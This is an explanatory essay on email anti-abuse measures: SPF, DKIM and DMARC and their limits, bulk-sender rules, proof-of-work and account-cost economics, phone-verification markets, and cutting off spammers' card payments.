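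Klensin (2008), who edited a later version of the SMTP standard, called mail "inherently insecure" because "even fairly casual users" could connect to a server and fool a naive recipient. But he thought that efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses were "largely misguided", since an assistant may write on a manager's behalf, for example, or a company may want error messages to go to a special mailbox. He put his trust in digital signatures that users add to their own messages, but few people adopted them. SPF, DKIM and DMARC identify only the domain, so a bank can use them to show that a message came from the bank, but not which employee wrote it.

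### A forged email from a bank

Suppose a bank sends its mail from northbank.example. A phisher uses a rented server to email one of the bank's customers as security@northbank.example and asks her to confirm her password.

Under SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, the bank publishes a list of its sending machines in the DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up domains. The entry could be as short as this:

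v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/28 -all

The middle part covers sixteen internet addresses, and "-all" means mail from any other machine should fail. If the phisher puts northbank.example on the envelope, the customer's mail server looks up the list, does not find the phisher's machine on it, and records a failure.

However, SPF checks the envelope address, while the customer reads the From line. The phisher can therefore register quickmailer.example, publish an SPF record that lists the rented server, and use that domain in the envelope address. The message passes the SPF check, and the customer still sees the bank's address.

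DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The bank keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the DNS. Its server signs each outgoing message and adds the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed text or used a different key. The phisher can't sign as the bank without the private key, but can send the message unsigned or with a valid signature from quickmailer.example.

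DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, closes this gap. A message needs at least one successful check for a domain that matches the From line, according to the rule that Herr and Levine (2026) set out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and the envelope domain matches the From domain) or (DKIM passes and the signing domain matches the From domain)

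Engineers call this match "alignment". Nearly all domain owners use the relaxed form, in which news.northbank.example matches northbank.example because both belong to the same organisation. The strict form requires identical domains. The phisher's email passes SPF and DKIM as quickmailer.example, but that domain doesn't match the bank's, so the email fails DMARC.

The bank publishes a policy for mail that fails authentication. "None" means that the bank has no preference, "quarantine" marks the message as suspicious, and "reject" means that the bank considers the use of its name invalid. The bank can also ask for regular reports on mail that uses its domain. These reveal forgeries and any of its own machines that it forgot to list.

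| Message | SPF | DKIM | Matches the From line? | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine email from the bank | pass | pass | yes | pass |
| Forgery with the bank's domain on the envelope | fail | no signature | no | fail |
| Forgery with quickmailer.example on the envelope | pass | pass | no | fail |
| Same lure sent from northbank-alerts.example | pass | pass | yes | pass |

### The same lure from a look-alike domain

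In the last row, the phisher registers northbank-alerts.example for perhaps ten dollars. The phisher then publishes a correct SPF record, a DKIM key and a DMARC policy of "reject", and sends the same text as before. Every check passes because the email does come from northbank-alerts.example.

Herr and Levine acknowledge this limit. They say DMARC can directly stop only the forgery of an exact domain, not the use of look-alike domains or misuse of the display name, the free text that appears beside an address. The phisher could write "North Bank Security" there and send from any domain. They add that a DMARC pass doesn't indicate whether the message is valuable or the domain's owner is honest.

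Levine had made the same objection more bluntly in February 2024, when someone on an internet history mailing list suggested accepting only encrypted mail. In *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email?* (Levine, 2024), he replied that authenticated mail is not necessarily mail anyone wants, "since bad guys can do that, too". Accepting mail only from acquaintances would replace spam with "the introduction problem", the difficulty of hearing from strangers, which he thought was, if anything, harder. Levine helped to write the DMARC standard, so he was objecting to the idea that authentication could sort good mail from bad, not to authentication itself.

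Most phishers seem to manage without forgery. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) examined PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, and found that only 10% forged the sender's address. The other 90% came from accounts or domains the attackers controlled. Authentication may still have been relevant to more than a tenth of phishing. Servers may refuse many forgeries before anyone can collect them, and some phishers may have given up forgery because it stopped working.

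DMARC is robust against forgery of a bank's domain, since rewording a message can't produce the bank's signature. It also works against many kinds of abuse, as the same check stops a fake invoice, an advertisement or a virus sent under that domain. But displacement is very easy, because a phisher who can't use the bank's domain needs only a similar one and a few minutes to set up its records.

### Slow adoption and the rules that ended it

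SPF dates from 2003. Czybik and colleagues cite earlier studies that found SPF on about 37% of the domains of the million most popular websites in 2014 and 54% in 2022, and their own scan in 2023 found 60%. A 2020 survey of 168 million domains found it on only a quarter.

Incentives help to explain the delay. A company that publishes these records has to track down every machine and outside service that sends its mail, and it risks losing messages if it misses one. It gets little protection unless receivers act on failed checks. But receivers couldn't refuse unauthenticated mail while so many honest senders had no records.

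Adoption was much faster when it was mandatory. In 2017 the US government gave its civilian agencies a year to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC and required them to move to a DMARC policy of "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules, the share of these agencies with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. A government can give its own agencies such an order, but most of the world's email senders are under no such authority.

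Large mailbox providers had power over those senders because they could refuse their mail. Google first required some form of authentication in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. In the same announcement, which Yahoo supported, Google set stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024.

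Once a domain sends about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day, Google permanently classes it as a bulk sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, at least one of which must match the From line, and to have a DMARC record. Marketing emails must let the reader unsubscribe with one click, and the share of messages that users report as spam should stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. Yahoo's definition of a bulk sender is looser. Its product director Marcel Becker, cited by the email delivery company Mailgun, thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself one.

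Google introduced penalties gradually. At first it returned temporary errors for a small portion of the messages that broke the rules, and in April 2024 it began rejecting some, as TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft set nearly the same requirements for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services, as its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains. When they took effect on May 5, 2025, Microsoft began rejecting bulk mail that failed them, which it might previously have sent to junk folders, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025).

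The RFC Editor (2026), which publishes internet standards, announced in May 2026 that DMARC had become a Proposed Standard, RFC 9989. The earlier specification had only been informational. By then Google had already required bulk senders to use DMARC for more than two years.

### What Google's figures measure

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them over the year. The number of bulk senders following best security practices rose by 50%. Valimail sells DMARC services, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

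None of these figures measures phishing. Google's count of unauthenticated messages falls when an honest shop sets up DKIM, but also when a phisher does. For scale, Kumaran wrote that Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, a rate that would reach 265 billion in less than eighteen days. The two totals count different things, though, because an unauthenticated message may have been an ordinary newsletter.

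Most of the new DMARC records also had the weakest policy, "none", and no address for reports. Google and Microsoft both accept this policy, so a shop can satisfy the rules by identifying its own mail, without asking anyone to refuse mail that forges its name. The American agencies had to adopt a stricter policy, so their experience is better evidence about protection against forgery than the surge in new records in early 2024.

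### Authentication as evidence of phishing

A filter could still treat a failed check as one clue among many. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, measured how informative this clue was, using more than 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion others that had reached Barracuda's customers. The rates for January 2020 were:

| Type of mail | Passed SPF or DKIM | Passed both SPF and DKIM | Passed DMARC |
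|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 39.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Phishing | 23.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% |

A company that refused every message that failed DMARC would have blocked about 90% of this phishing, but also 70% of its legitimate mail. Failures were 1.28 times as common in phishing as in legitimate mail (89.6% against 70.0%), so a failure raised the odds that a message was phishing by only 28%. About one message in 9,200 was phishing that month. The rate was about one in 7,200 among messages that failed DMARC and one in 26,000 among those that passed.

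Luo and colleagues then trained a model on twelve features of each email's origin and delivery. The authentication results contributed least to its decisions. The most useful features were how much phishing had previously come from the same internet address and what share of that address's mail was phishing.

These results probably understate how effective authentication was at the time. The data included only delivered messages, so any forgeries that servers refused are missing. Three-quarters of the organisations also used an extra filtering service in front of their mailboxes. These services forward mail from their own machines, which may have caused some legitimate messages to fail SPF.

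More importantly, the data come from January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021, years before the bulk-sender rules. If nearly all honest senders now authenticate their mail, a failure is much more suspicious than it was then. For example, if the share of legitimate mail that passes DMARC rose from 30% to 95% while the share of phishing that passes stayed at 10.4%, a failure would be about 18 times as common in phishing as in legitimate mail. But if phishers also adopted authentication and 90% of their messages passed, a failure would be only twice as common in phishing.

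Later evidence suggests that phishers can adapt in this way. Most of the emails in PhishPot came from accounts and domains that the attackers controlled, for which valid records are easy to obtain. The loan scam that Microsoft traced in February 2026 was sent through a marketing service with valid authentication. However, Liu and colleagues counted forged addresses, not DMARC results, and Microsoft described a single campaign. To measure how much phishing now passes DMARC, researchers would need to repeat the enterprise study on mail sent after 2024.

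### Careless records and forwarded mail

A pass is only as reliable as the records the email is checked against. Czybik and colleagues examined over 12 million domains and found that 56.5% had an SPF record. Only 2.9% of the records contained errors or ineffective rules, but 34.7% of the domains allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Herr and Levine attribute such broad lists to years of lax enforcement, during which domain owners faced no consequences for careless records.

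An overly broad SPF list can let a forged email pass authentication. SPF lets a domain include another organisation's list in its own, which helps companies that send mail through an outside provider. If the bank included every machine of a large hosting company, the phisher could try to rent one of them. The forged email would then pass SPF with northbank.example on both the envelope and the From line, so it would also pass DMARC. Czybik and colleagues confirmed in a case study that broad records make forgery easier. They also wrote to 111,951 operators with faulty records. Two weeks later, owners had corrected 3.3% of the entries.

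Legitimate mail can also fail authentication when it takes an indirect route. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who uses an alumni address that forwards to her real mailbox. The bank's email usually fails SPF there because it arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list of approved senders. A DKIM signature generally stays valid after forwarding, so Herr and Levine require domains with a policy of "reject" to sign their messages.

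Mailing lists are harder to accommodate because they often edit messages, for example by adding a footer, which can break the signature. A subscriber's mail server then rejects the message. After enough rejections, the list's software treats the subscriber's address as invalid and removes it from the list. Most lists now avoid this by replacing the sender's address in the From line with one of their own. Klensin warned in 2008 that restrictions on sender addresses would frustrate legitimate uses, as they later did with mailing lists.

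Herr and Levine therefore forbid receivers to reject a message solely because it failed DMARC and its domain has a policy of "reject". Without other evidence, a receiver should treat the message as suspicious. They don't expect this to change much, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail. A technical fix called ARC, which lets each server along the route record the checks it made, is still not widely used after years of work. Google nonetheless requires forwarders and mailing lists to use ARC, and exempts them from the matching rule. Levine proposed that lists wrap each message whole inside another one, a technique available since the 1990s, but hardly any mail programs display such messages well.

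### A name for reputation to attach to

If criminals can authenticate too, the main value of authentication may be that it gives receivers a stable name to attach a reputation to. Herr and Levine support part of this claim. Mail that passes DMARC reliably belongs to the domain on its From line, so a receiver can judge the domain by it. Mail that fails should not count against the domain, because a stranger may have sent it. Google's complaint limit depends on this distinction, since otherwise a spammer could forge a shop's address and the complaints would count against the shop.

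The results of Luo and colleagues partly support the claim. Past behaviour was a much better guide than authentication. When Barracuda added a detector that used past behaviour to give internet addresses scores, recalculated daily, the company flagged 3% to 5% more phishing, and manual checks found no false positives. But a receiving server can see internet addresses without SPF or DKIM, so reputation can work without an authenticated name.

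Internet addresses identify senders poorly when many customers share them. In the study by Luo and colleagues, networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of the phishing and about 60% of the legitimate mail, so a score for the whole network is a poor guide to any one sender. An authenticated domain could separate a phisher from an honest company that rents space from the same provider, though the study did not test this. It would help little against phishers who move quickly. In one Russian hosting network, the busiest machines sent all their phishing within half an hour, and someone who abandons machines that fast can abandon domains too.

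For some organisations, blocking forgery matters more than building a reputation. People already trust the name of a tax office or a bank, and a DMARC policy of "reject" makes its exact domain much harder to forge. Reputation matters more for bulk mail, because a newsletter sender has few impersonators and a long history for a provider to judge.

An authenticated domain can also help catch phishing when the domain has no history. Liu and colleagues built PiMRef to check whether an email's domain belongs to the organisation the sender claims to represent. The system reads the email's words from an image, as Microsoft's filter can. A language model then identifies the organisation, and the system looks up its official domains in a database. If the email came from a different domain and also contains an instruction, such as to click a link, PiMRef flags it. The look-alike bank email would fail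 this test even before anyone had reported its domain.

PiMRef caught 86.4% of 14,672 personalised phishing emails written by a language model, and wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate mail. If one message in 100,000 were spear phishing, it would flag more than 900 legitimate messages for each attack it caught. It may therefore suit warnings better than automatic blocking, especially as it can show the reader the expected domain.

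PiMRef can't detect an email that forges a domain exactly, so Liu and colleagues rely on DMARC to stop it first. If a phisher forged northbank.example, the claimed sender and the domain would agree, and PiMRef would raise no alarm. Neither DMARC nor PiMRef helps when the attacker has taken over a real account at the bank, because the email then comes from the right domain with a valid signature. For such cases, Liu and colleagues point to signs of unusual sender behaviour and to controls on how a company approves requests.

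## Charging senders: proof-of-work, postage and the price of accounts

Authentication and reputation leave the cost of sending an email close to zero. A long line of proposals would raise it instead, so that bulk abuse stops paying. Whether a charge works depends on what a message earns, because spam makes a profit only while

response rate × revenue per sale > cost per message

The response rate is the share of all messages sent that end in a sale. Everything that filters stop therefore lowers it.

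### What a spam email earns

In 2008 researchers in California measured the response rate by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers used to send spam. Some of the computers sent the emails, while others relayed orders from the operators. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became relays, and altered the orders they passed on so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Storm would have sent the emails anyway. The copy of the online pharmacy took no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

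Over 26 days the relays passed on orders for 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, and their orders came to $2,731.88. That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails, at about $98 each:

(28 ÷ 347.6 million) × $97.57 = $0.0000079 per message

A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have wiped out this revenue. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would pay 22 cents a year.

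The margin was already thin. Spammers for hire charged about $80 per million messages, ten times what the same number of pharmacy emails brought in, so the researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. They estimated the campaign's revenue across the whole botnet at roughly $7,000 a day, but warned against applying their response rate to other spam.

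A small charge looks even more attractive when the harm from spam is compared with what spammers earn. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants earn about $200 million worldwide, or roughly a dollar for every hundred dollars of harm.

However, a charge that deters one kind of abuse can be far too low to deter another. Storm also sent emails that tried to infect the recipient's computer, and about one in 226,000 succeeded. If an infected machine was worth more than $1.80 to the operators, these emails earned more than the pharmacy ones. The personalised phishing messages in the experiment with 7,700 participants cost about three cents each to write, which is nearly 4,000 times what a pharmacy email earned. Postage of a thousandth of a cent won't deter an attacker who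 can pay that much.

### Paying with computation

Collecting real money for every email would require a worldwide payment system, and hardly anyone wanted to build one. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the approach now called proof-of-work, which requires computing time from senders instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient would accept the message only with a solution attached.

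The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back published in 1997. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can work backwards from a desired number to a text. Sending an email then goes like this:

1. The sender's computer writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and a counter.
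2. It computes the hash of that line and checks whether the result, in binary, starts with the required number of zeros.
3. If it doesn't, the computer changes the counter and tries again.
4. Once it succeeds, it attaches the line to the email.
5. The recipient's computer hashes the line once, and checks the zeros, the address and the time. It also checks that nobody has used the same line before.

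Each extra zero doubles the expected work. With 20 zeros, the sender needs about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer with a million recipients has to solve a million puzzles.

Computers differ greatly in speed, though. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a good desktop computer in 2004 could take an hour on a handheld one. Dwork and others therefore designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less. This reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest machines to a factor of about four.

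### How hard the puzzle has to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked what puzzle would stop spam and whether honest senders could tolerate it. Using estimates of world email traffic, they calculated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they exempted from the puzzle.

Laurie and Clayton began with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about a dollar a day to own and run, and the spammer wants another dollar a day in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and they thought that price could return if spam became scarce. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 emails bring in two dollars. The puzzle must therefore take at least 43 seconds, so that a machine running day and night can't send more than 2,000 emails a day.

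But spammers were already using other people's computers, which cost them almost nothing. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines, in line with estimates for a single virus that year. Holding spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve. The owners might never notice, since the puzzles could run while their computers were idle.

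Laurie and Clayton then compared these limits with one weekday's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. They allowed for honest people owning slower machines than a spammer would buy.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers over the limit, counted by the day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
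| Customers over the limit, counted by the hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine runs 24 hours a day, while many people switched on a computer, sent a batch of mail and switched it off. The limits were only four to eight times the average person's use, whereas Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude.

The Storm experiment weakens half of this argument. Laurie and Clayton took a response rate of about 0.003% from newspaper reports, about 370 times Storm's rate. At Storm's revenue per message, a spammer who needs two dollars a day from each machine must send about 254,000 emails a day from it, and a puzzle that takes a third of a second to solve would prevent that. Proof-of-work might have been quite practical against this kind of spam if spammers had to buy their computers.

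The other half still holds, as Storm shows. Even with the 346-second puzzle in place, a million hijacked machines could send 250 million messages a day. At Storm's revenue per message, these would earn about $2,000 a day. The spammer would have almost no computing costs because the machines' owners would bear them, while honest senders would have to cover their own.

### A puzzle that depends on reputation

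Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that not everyone has to solve the same puzzle. In their scheme, an unknown sender must solve a puzzle that takes 350 seconds. After 14 messages without any sign of spam, the puzzle takes only 10 seconds. If a filter flags a message as spam, the sender goes back to 350-second puzzles for the next 14 messages.

They simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52. The figure for honest senders can be checked by hand. The chance of at least one false alarm in 14 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%, so an honest sender spends about 0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 350 = 54 seconds per message, close to the simulated 52.

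The same arithmetic shows that the filter can miss most spam and still slow spammers down, because one detection increases the computing time required for the next 14 messages. A filter that catches only 30% of spam has less than a 1% chance of missing 14 spam messages in a row. False alarms are much more damaging than missed spam. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, honest senders would need an average of 184 seconds of computing per email. New senders would need the most computing time, 82 minutes for their first 14 emails. Liu and Camp justified this treatment of new senders by citing a security company's finding that more than 95% of mail from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious.

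Liu's reply, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), accepts that a uniform puzzle fails, because any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers also hinders legitimate users. The revised scheme needs a spam filter and a record of each sender's behaviour, and a provider that has both can already sort mail without puzzles, as Gmail did with its reputation scores. The puzzle still helps wrongly suspected senders, whose messages are delayed rather than lost. But a spammer who hijacks a computer with a clean record also gets the easier puzzle until a filter detects the spam. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* argued that "on a net full of zombies, proof of work doesn't work", where zombies are hijacked computers.

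Email providers never adopted proof-of-work widely. Liu's simulation assumed that everyone would switch at once, and he suggested that low adoption might explain why it had little effect in practice. Microsoft developed a system called Penny Black, in which a central server would issue a ticket for each email, but Liu pointed out that this could let Microsoft see who was writing to whom, including inside rival companies.

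Hearn objected that real postage fails to distinguish spam from other bulk mail, since social networks and mailing lists send enormous volumes that people want. He also thought that free communication with anyone on earth was too great an achievement to give up. He preferred a deposit, in which a sender would destroy some bitcoin once to establish an identity, prove it with a cryptographic signature, and then send as much mail as he liked for as long as that identity kept its reputation.

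### Charging for the account

A provider can get much the same result by making accounts costly to replace. Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, showed that it need not charge for every message, as long as the spammer's costs over the life of an account exceed his profits from it:

cost per message = cost of an account ÷ messages sent before the provider closes it

Suppose opening an account takes two cents' worth of effort and the provider closes it at the first complaint. If one recipient in a thousand complains, the spammer can send about a thousand messages from each account. Each message then costs 0.002 cents, two and a half times what a Storm pharmacy email earned. An honest user pays the two cents once and keeps the account for years. The spammer's cost per message depends as much on the complaint rate as on the price of an account, so Goodman and Rounthwaite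 also proposed standards to encourage people to complain.

Sites usually made people solve a CAPTCHA to open an account. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the industry that solved them, partly by buying from eight solving services. Software turned out to be a poor investment, and the owner of one service told them that automated solving was "a big waste of time". A site could change its puzzles faster than a programmer could write a new solver. They also estimated that a $10,000 solver with 30% accuracy would need 65 million attempts to become cheaper than hiring people.

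Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheap. Workers, many of them apparently in China, earned about $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 and as little as 50 cents by 2010. Customers paid from $1 per thousand and typically got an answer in 14 seconds, and nearly nine in ten answers were right. In December 2009, Microsoft deployed a new kind of CAPTCHA that asked users to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Within six weeks, one service supported it at double its normal price.

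CAPTCHAs could no longer keep out bots run by anyone with a dollar to spend on a solving service. Motoyama and colleagues argued that they still limited abuse by adding a cost to each account. At a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA and a thousandth of a cent in revenue per spam message, a spammer must send about 100 messages from a new webmail account to break even. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. The cost also drives out the least efficient abusers. One solving service had thousands of customers, but between five and ten of them generated 75% of its traffic.

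AI models have since become able to read distorted text and recognise cats, so sites can no longer rely on these tasks to block software. A provider that wants to keep accounts expensive now has to require something scarcer than the ability to solve a picture puzzle.

### Phone numbers and the market for fake accounts

Gmail asked suspicious new users for a phone number and sent a code to it. Nearly every honest user already has a number, but someone who wants ten thousand accounts must get numbers in bulk. Hearn recalls that when his team began work on sign-ups, a thousand Gmail accounts cost about $25 on the black market, and that the team roughly quadrupled the price. A thousand Hotmail accounts cost $10. He described the aim as accounts that are "free yet also cost money", depending on how many a person needs.

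At $100 per thousand, an account costs ten cents, and a spammer with Storm's revenue per message has to send about 12,700 messages to recover that. Other measures also contributed to the rise in price, including programs that Hearn wrote to detect automated sign-ups, but the phone check set the upper limit. Large sites let wrongly suspected users verify their accounts by phone, and once accounts cost more than about ten cents, it became profitable to buy SIM cards and use up their numbers.

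The check also makes honest users give up some privacy. Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, so a government can use a phone number to identify the person behind an otherwise anonymous account.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a phone check, covering more than 500 platforms. These were the average prices over the year to July 2025:

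| Country of the phone number | Price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Telephone regulation that no platform controls therefore makes the same check cost an abuser almost fifty times as much in Japan as in Britain. Sellers can also use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a defence that many sites share lets attackers spread the cost of getting past it.

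Expensive phone numbers in one country protect a platform only if the abuser needs a number from that country. Few readers will notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia, so the abuser can register wherever numbers are cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's number, which makes a foreign account easier to spot. Verifications for these two cost about a dollar on average, compared with eight cents for Meta, and their prices rose by 15% and 12% in the month before national elections. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such link.

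Regulation has displaced some of the trade. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce these verifications. The index records prices and stock, so it could show whether the law raises British prices, but not directly whether abuse falls. The researchers infer from these data that expensive numbers probably suppress malicious activity.

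### Charging for AI-made volume

Proof-of-work returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Their traffic was overloading small sites, especially those that host open-source software. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before it can load a page. Solving it usually takes a few seconds at most, and the browser then receives a pass that normally lasts a week. When the GNOME software project turned Anubis on, only about 3% of requests got through, out of some 80,000 in two and a half hours.

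The cost of solving the puzzle probably had little to do with this. Many scrapers didn't run the JavaScript code in web pages, so they would have failed a puzzle of any difficulty. By August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg was seeing scrapers that solved the puzzles. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of a dollar a day for a computer, a one-second puzzle costs about a thousandth of a cent, so a scraper could get into 10,000 sites for 12 cents. A harder puzzle would mostly delay readers with old phones.

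Submissions raise a similar problem, because a language model can write a plausible bug report in seconds and a volunteer may need hours to refute it. The organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper under submission. This charges for volume and spares the researcher with a single paper. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which lets a software project refuse code from anyone whom a trusted member hasn't vouched for. Established contributors can carry on as before, but a capable stranger has to find a sponsor, which is Levine's "introduction problem" again.

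At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, instead stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. This lowered what a bad report could earn, whereas a fee would have raised the cost of submitting one. Cutting off card payments to spammers also works by reducing what they can earn.

### When the cost falls on abusers

A charge on accounts makes each email cost spammers more than honest senders, which a uniform puzzle on every email can't do. If an honest user keeps a ten-cent account for ten years and sends 60 emails a day, each email costs about 0.00005 cents. If the provider closes a spammer's account after a thousand messages, each message costs 0.01 cents, which is over 200 times as much and well above what each of Storm's emails earned. A deposit that only abusers lose has the same effect.

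The provider has to recognise the abuser to close the account or keep the deposit, so the charge still depends on a classifier or on complaints. It depends on them less than a filter does, because the provider can miss thousands of messages and still make the account unprofitable. That stops being true when a single message can earn a lot. A fraudster who expects $5,000 from one victim could buy a new Japanese phone number for every attempt and still profit if one in a thousand succeeded.

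## Cutting off payments to spammers and AI "nudify" services

Filters, authentication and charges all act on the message or its sender. But a spam pharmacy like the one the Storm botnet advertised also has to collect its customers' money, so a defender can stop it by closing the account that receives the card payments.

### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which suppliers spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam, some from security companies and some from botnet software they ran themselves. Their programs opened almost 15 million of these links as a customer's browser would, and retrieved over 6 million pages. Most links led to the same sites again and again, so the crawl covered the domains behind 98% of all the links collected.

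They concentrated on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, which accounted for 365 million links and 69,002 domains. Similarities in the pages' code showed that only 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes, were behind all these shops. A programme designs the shop, takes the payment and arranges delivery, while independent spammers advertise it for a commission, typically 30% to 50%.

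One email shows how many suppliers a sale involved. On October 27 the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. The machine that looked up the domain was in China, the shop's server was in Brazil and the payment page was in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai in India.

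To identify the banks, Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer told them which bank had claimed the money. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56, and all but seven of those orders arrived. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised payments. The researchers then assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, and weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it. On that measure, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. The figure is a share of spam because the researchers could not see sales.

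Other suppliers were concentrated too, but spammers could replace them easily:

| What the shop needs | Concentration in 2010 | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | one Russian registrar had almost 40% of domains | under $1 in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | one Romanian company had just over 10% | $5 to $10 per thousand hijacked computers in Asia |
| Bank account for card payments | three banks had over 95% | setup fees, background checks and a wait of days or weeks |

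A bank account takes longer to get because the shop's bank is liable for the shop's debts. If customers dispute their charges and the shop has vanished, the bank has to refund them. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies. Others investigate the business first, and the card network and a payment processor also have to be involved. Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary that would provide a working account in under five days.

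The bank also keeps some of the shop's money as security. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks commonly withheld 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A programme that takes $2 million a month could have $1.2 million withheld after six months and lose it all if the bank closed the account over a complaint, whereas losing a domain costs a dollar.

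Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks block their customers' payments to the few banks that served spammers, at least for certain categories of goods bought online. A list of these banks could be updated through test purchases faster than a programme could open a new account, which they called "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". American banks already blocked some payments for online gambling in this way. Over another four months of test purchases, the researchers found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

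### What happened when brand owners complained

Something close to the proposal began in 2011, though nobody adopted it in that form. Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners could now buy a counterfeit from a shop and report it to the card network, which would trace the shop's bank and require the bank to act.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for over two years, placing 429 successful orders out of 676 attempts. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared from their purchases within 30 days. They then looked at what happened to the next order from the same programme:

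| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints forced pharmacy programmes to change banks but did not make them any more likely to stop selling. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, lost its accounts at two banks after complaints in November 2011 and soon opened a new one at each. When further complaints closed those, it moved to two banks in China. McCoy and colleagues estimate that replacing a banking relationship takes weeks, so each closure was still expensive.

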